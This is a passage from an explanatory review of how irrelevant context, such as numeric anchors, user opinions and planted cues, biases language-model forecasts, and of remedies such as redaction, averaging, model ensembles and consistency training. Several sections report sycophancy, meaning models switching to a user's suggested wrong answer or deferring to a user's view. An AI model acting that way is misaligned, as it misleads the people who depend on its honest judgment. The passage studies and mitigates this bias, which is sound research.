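Owusu and colleagues turned 100 factual questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. In a control prompt, a string of Xs replaced the number. The researchers measured how much the number raised the model's score for the anchor relative to its score for the correct option.

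They then estimated which connections between the model's components carried the shift. To test the estimate, they ran the control prompt, kept the chosen connections unchanged and replaced everything else with values from the run with the anchor number. If the anchor works mainly through the chosen connections, the result should stay close to the control. The best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a higher score means recovering more of the effect with fewer connections. The equivalent method for whole components scored only 0.60 to 0.71, so the effect seems to depend more on the connections between components than on a few biased components.

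Low and high anchors had their effects through similar connections, and about two thirds of the top 5% were the same for both. But further training changed which connections mattered. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% recovered 92% of a low anchor's effect, while the top 5% from the chat version of the same model recovered only 29%. A fix aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working when a developer updates the model.

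The important connections were in earlier layers in the Llama models than in the Qwen models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* also traced anchoring to the early layers of a Llama model, but used only ten questions.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how an anchor changed the probability that a model gave to each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions asked what percentage of United Nations members belonged to some group, such as Asian countries. Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the probability-weighted average answer by about 7 percentage points in a typical model. The six models were old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

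Valencia-Clavijo also divided each prompt into four parts and calculated how much the anchor added to the log-probability of each answer, averaged over every combination of the other three parts. In one model, GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor usually raised the average answer but lowered this contribution. Both results can be true because the study averages the contribution over all 101 answers. That average measures whether the anchor makes percentage answers more likely in general, not which percentages become more likely.

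### Do the same pathways carry other kinds of context?

In multiple-choice tests, they partly do. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four cues that pointed to a wrong option:

- a user's suggested answer
- a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- a worked example that gave the same question a wrong answer

Researchers took cases where a cue had changed a model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one the cue suggested. They then reset eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue. In three models, this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of cases, while resetting eight random heads restored it in at most 8%. In a larger Qwen model, the effect was spread across more heads.

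These heads existed before the models were trained as assistants. Training a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, made it follow cues in chat at least as often as a fully trained assistant. The final stage of training, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

These results suggest that a remedy for one kind of irrelevant context could help with others. But the same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. Forecasts often come at the end of long written reasoning, and none of these studies traced how a remark affects such a forecast.

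### Ignoring the text or removing it

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant text. Instructions to forget later events worked only partly, as the tests with pretended cutoff dates showed, and general advice to be careful does no better against anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* counted how many of its 100 questions showed clear anchoring under different remedies:

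| Remedy | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting a standard first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |
| Training on the model's own unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |

Each question accounts for about one percentage point, so many of these differences could be due to chance. No remedy came close to removing the effect, and the one that helped Llama most did not help Qwen.

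Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared ignoring information with never having it. They gave two models 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then measured how far each answer was, in log-odds of "yes", from the answer the model gave when it didn't have that information:

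| Prompt | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Told to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Asked to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Given a redacted version too, and told to use only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, though some of that movement may come just from adding text to the prompt. But the instructions also reduced the average differences between groups, so a test that measured only average bias would have made them look helpful.

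The remedy that worked was to ask a fresh copy of the model, given only the redacted scenario. When the researchers put the copy's answer into the original conversation, both models usually adopted it, and their answers were closer to the blind ones than without a remedy. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A forecasting service should therefore use the copy's answer directly, so that the model that saw the irrelevant text can't reject it.

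Redaction has its own problems. The models rarely consulted a copy unless told to set the information aside, and even then did so at most 35% of the time. When Qwen wrote the redacted prompt, it often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. In forecasting, the program that redacts the prompt also has to judge which remarks are relevant, and it might delete evidence. Users can't remove the provider's hidden text. These experiments also covered only two models, and they measured decisions rather than forecasts.

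Disputed remarks should be reworded rather than deleted. If a user writes "I'm sure there will be a deal", a service could pass on "One person following the talks expects a deal." The forecaster would still get the opinion, but would have less reason to defer to the user.

### Averaging over answers and contexts

Averaging repeated answers to the same prompt reduces sampling noise but leaves any shift that affects every answer. Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging made forecasts only slightly more coherent, because 95% of the answers were already identical. Jhang's method of asking for several estimates in one reply had mixed effects, and because those estimates share a context, irrelevant material in it could shift all of them.

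Averaging over different contexts can remove more. Suppose each answer equals p + m + c + e, where p is the average forecast without irrelevant context, m is a shift common to all the contexts used, c is the extra shift from one particular context, and e is sampling noise. If c and e are independent and average zero, the mean of n answers spread evenly over k contexts has an expected squared distance from p of

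m² + Var(c)/k + Var(e)/n

Here is the typical distance (the square root of this expression) when m is 2 percentage points and c and e each have a standard deviation of 4:

| Design | Typical distance from p |
|---|---|
| One answer | 6.0 points |
| 20 answers in one context | 4.6 points |
| 4 answers in each of 5 contexts | 2.8 points |
| 1 answer in each of 20 contexts | 2.4 points |

With a fixed number of answers, varying the context is better than repeating it. But no number of contexts brings the distance below 2 points, because m never cancels.

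Averaging forecasts made with opposite irrelevant contexts doesn't necessarily cancel their effects. Suppose a model's forecast is 15%, but it moves a fifth of the way towards any number in the prompt. Mentioning a phone battery at 10% changes the forecast to 14%, and mentioning one at 90% changes it to 30%. These forecasts average 22% because the battery levels average 50%. The shifts would cancel only if the battery levels averaged 15%, and nobody knows the right number in advance. It is safer to remove the battery remark and use averaging for features that every prompt must have, such as its wording and the order of the evidence.

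### Combining different models

Combining models helps to the extent that they disagree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the standard formula:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If two models give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from their mean, so their variance is 0.01. The combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is the average squared error minus the variance.

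*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions, and concluded that the three act like one forecaster with added noise. But the correlation is weak evidence for that because, as with the squared errors discussed earlier, errors on the same questions correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, two programs that independently chose forecasts at random between 25% and 75% would have errors with a correlation of about 0.92. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so the average of their forecasts would still be 11 points too high.

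Aitchison and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. They looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Several leading models gave very similar forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from a specially trained version of GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced the score the most, although it was the third most accurate model by itself. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and did not calculate margins of error, so this exact combination may have come out best partly by chance.

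Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pairs of models on ForecastBench, using separate data to set each model's weight. In 11 of 16 groups, some pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. Each group had about 70 possible pairs on average, so this shows only that some good pairs exist. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

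None of these studies varied irrelevant context, but earlier results suggest which shifts would cancel out when models are combined. Made-up words before a question affected different questions in different models, and a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction about half of the time, so combining models should reduce shifts like these. It would reduce deference to the user much less, because all six models in the test with Emma's opinion moved further towards the user's view than towards hers.

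### Asking related questions together

In the stock experiment, asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly removed the incoherence, presumably because the model could choose probabilities that were consistent with each other. Asking about only an event and its complement in the same prompt also helped. Most users wouldn't ask this way, but a service could do it for them.

This makes the forecasts coherent but may not remove the shift caused by irrelevant context. In the earlier example, a remark raised one forecast from 30% to 38% and left its complement at 70%, for a total of 108%. Subtracting 4 points from each gives 34% and 66%, which are coherent but each still 4 points from the forecast made without the remark. If the model had answered both questions in one session and given 38% and 62%, there would be no inconsistency to correct, and the whole shift would remain. Andrews and Sarkar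 ran the joint questions without any stray remarks, so their experiment doesn't show whether asking the questions together protects against the effect of such remarks.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without irrelevant text. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, write this goal as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is the prompt, g changes something irrelevant in it, and f gives the model's answer.

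In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested two training methods for reducing sycophancy. The first takes the model's answer to a plain question and trains it to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong option. The second trains the model's internal activations to match those from the plain prompt. In a preliminary test that showed why this might work, the researchers copied the plain prompt's activations into a small Gemma model, which then avoided following the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, including in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the first method didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

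This training uses the model's own answers as targets, so it can't correct a bad answer to the plain question. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic.

Another risk is that a model learns to ignore useful information. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four training methods on two small models. When cues came before the answer options, those suggesting the correct answer lost about as much influence as those suggesting a wrong one. The training examples had always put the cue before the question, and when it came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods prevented less than a tenth of the errors. The attention heads that carry cues still accounted for most of the remaining errors.

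A model that stops responding to correct suggestions isn't always making a mistake. If a suggestion comes from someone who knows nothing, the model should ignore it even when it happens to be right. The prompts didn't indicate whether the person was well informed, so a model could separate good suggestions from bad ones only by using what it already knew about the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained models would ignore a news report, but it does show that a test using only wrong suggestions can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that ignores people's suggestions altogether.

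Training can reward accuracy instead. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which the cues were right half the time and the model earned a reward for correct answers. Its performance held up when the cue was right. For forecasts, a developer could add random remarks to resolved questions and reward a low Brier score. But a shift of 5 points typically raises the score by only 0.0025, so the reward would be a weak signal. Pairs of prompts would give a clearer signal. In some pairs, one prompt would add a stray remark that should change nothing, and in others it would add evidence that should move the forecast.

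Andrews and Sarkar suggest using arbitrage profit as a training signal, since it can be calculated without knowing how events turn out. Training would also have to reward accuracy, because coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

### A procedure for a forecasting service

A service could combine the cheaper remedies without retraining a model:

1. Strip the prompt. One session extracts the event, the deadline, the criteria for deciding the outcome and the dated evidence. A fresh session receives only these, with today's date stated explicitly.
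2. Randomise what must stay. The service writes several versions with different wordings and orders of evidence, after checking that they all mean the same thing.
3. Repeat each version at least twice in separate sessions, using more than one model if possible.
4. Report the spread with the average, and say how much of it comes from the choice of version.

Suppose a homeowner asks about flood risk, and insurance is worth buying above 20%. The service writes ten versions of the question and asks one model each version twice. The overall average is 18%. The averages for the ten versions have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, while answers to the same version have a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the version averages is 3.5² = 12.25, of which sampling noise contributes 3²/2 = 4.5. The remaining 7.75 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 points between versions.

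A single answer to a randomly chosen version would then have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, about three in ten would be above 20% and would favour buying insurance. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 15.5% to 20.5%, so the service should tell the homeowner that the forecast is too close to 20% to determine whether to buy insurance.

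This interval shows how much the answer depends on wording and chance. It doesn't include errors that all the versions share, such as those caused by a line in the provider's hidden text that raises every forecast. To test whether stripping the prompt matters, the service could put the removed text back for a random sample of requests and compare the forecasts. In another sample, it could leave out an important piece of evidence to check that the forecasts still respond to relevant information.
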